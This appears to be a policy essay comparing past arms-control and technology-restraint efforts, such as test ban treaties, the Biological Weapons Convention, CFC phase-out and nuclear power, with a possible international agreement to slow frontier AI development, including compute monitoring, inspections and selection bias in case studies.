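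The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the places where countries could detect them from a distance. It still allowed underground tests, partly because the Soviet Union would not accept as many inspections as the United States wanted. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the nuclear powers kept developing weapons by testing them underground. A cap on training compute could likewise push AI companies towards better algorithms, which are harder to monitor than compute.

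Other agreements limited the weapons themselves. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up most of their planned and future missile defences. This is a fairly close precedent for an AI agreement, since each side gave up a possible military advantage on condition that the other did too. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002 to build defences against countries other than Russia. Russia suspended its participation in New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, before that treaty expired.

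Finke reviewed eight treaties and found that none specifies what its members must achieve before it ends. Most let a country leave if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. For AI, Finke suggests four months' notice, because a developer has built a frontier data centre in about that time. MIRI's draft requires a year's notice, which would give the remaining members longer to respond but might discourage governments from signing.

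Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States would have handed dangerous nuclear work to an international agency, but kept its own bombs until controls were in place. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites the researcher Boudreaux's conclusion that rivals are unlikely to see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. China could make the same complaint about an AI agreement that left America's chip restrictions in place.

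### How the Soviet Union broke the germ weapons ban

No country has withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme as the treaty took effect. It did much of the work through Biopreparat, a network of laboratories that claimed to do civilian research. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and a defector revealed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention.

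Secrecy was possible because much of the equipment for making germ weapons can also make vaccines, and the convention has no inspectors. A country could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. MIRI's draft AI treaty has a similar flaw, because the United States and China could each block inspections at home.

Governments later negotiated an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly to protect companies' trade secrets. AI companies would probably object to inspections for the same reason.

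### How frontier AI compares

Five cases are too few to show exactly what makes restraint succeed, but they suggest that low commercial value helps without being necessary or sufficient. Governments phased out CFCs despite their commercial value, and the Soviet Union made germ weapons even though they had almost no market. Whether substitutes were cheap and violations were visible better explains the different outcomes.

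**Few producers** make the chips that frontier AI depends on, and this is the strongest reason to think it could be restrained. Carlsmith considers this narrow supply chain a significant source of leverage, and governments can use it to track where new chips go. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that AI may need more monitoring than other technologies because its infrastructure also has so many harmless uses.

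CFC producers had a substitute to sell, whereas AI companies in a slowdown would be giving up the product they most want to build. Existing models and specialised tools, such as those for drug discovery, could meet some of the demand. They would not satisfy a government that wants a military lead or a company that has promised investors superintelligence.

**Visible violations.** Inspectors can recognise a nuclear power plant early in its construction, but AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* points out that they may struggle to distinguish a data centre training an AI from one updating a search engine. Violations involving frontier AI are therefore more like those involving germ weapons than CFCs in how visible they are, though large data centres are much easier to find than small laboratories.

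**Commercial value.** Scientists broke the recombinant DNA rules in pursuit of a single drug, and far more money is at stake in AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) concludes that voluntary measures will not be enough, because companies and governments have too much to gain by breaking them.

**A shared view of the danger.** Finke argues that fear of nuclear war led governments to accept inspections they would otherwise have found too intrusive. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at one in three or higher. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 also gave governments evidence of a danger that was hard to dispute. American and Chinese leaders do not yet agree on how dangerous AI is.

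Berg thought the public trusted the scientists of 1974 because they raised the alarm about their own work. The AI chief executives did the same in 2026, but they own shares in the companies they want to restrain, so critics find it easier to doubt their motives.

A disaster might change opinion quickly, though not necessarily in a useful way. AI Impacts considers Chernobyl a strong argument for better reactors, but much of the public took it as an argument against nuclear power altogether.

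AI may also need a higher standard of compliance. Someone who worries about nuclear waste probably thinks two power plants are about twice as bad as one. But if a single AI system could cause a global catastrophe, a ban that stopped 95 per cent of dangerous projects might still fail. Partial compliance would gain time but would not be reliable indefinitely.

### The selection problem

These cases may make restraint look easier than it is, because they include only technologies that somebody tried to restrain. People usually try restraint when they think it has a chance, so the list may leave out many technologies that nobody tried to stop.

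There is also a bias in the other direction. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that people remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties but forget technologies that nobody built. Governments undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Nobody built the bomb planned by the physicist Edward Teller, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay or restraint, though many need further study.

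Some of these cases are weak examples of restraint. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous, and electric cars probably lost to petrol cars a century ago largely because of their batteries. Several countries that gave up nuclear weapons programmes had American protection as a partial substitute. Maas acknowledges that the reasons for restraint are often hard to separate.

AI Impacts, a research group, offers a better test by looking at technologies that seemed to offer enormous benefits:

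- Geoengineering, such as reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. Opposition from scientists and campaigners has prevented most of the necessary experiments.
- Nuclear power could save some countries tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year. Italy banned it, and American safety rules have raised construction costs about tenfold.
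- Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, might have brought Covid-19 vaccines more than a month earlier. Ethical rules held them back until ordinary trials had succeeded.

These examples partly answer the objection by showing that people sometimes leave very large benefits unused. They do not show how often this happens, since AI Impacts also chose cases in which restraint had happened. A fair estimate would need a list of tempting technologies chosen without knowing which ones people had held back.

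The benefits in these cases were also spread across society. A company that cooled the planet could not charge everyone who benefited, and a vaccine maker would not have earned much more by finishing a month earlier. AI Impacts calls uncertainty about who would profit the biggest reason to doubt its own examples. AI companies can charge for what they build, so they have a much stronger reason to continue.

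In 2022, Maas listed public aversion among the conditions that had helped past restraint but were weaker or missing for AI. Most Americans now think AI is developing too fast, and voters have rejected data centres in local ballots. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* suggests that such local opposition can matter, because resistance to individual nuclear plants grew into a national movement. But that movement took years to grow. Opponents stopped a planned reactor at Bodega Bay in California in 1964, 15 years before the accident at Three Mile Island turned many more Americans against nuclear power.
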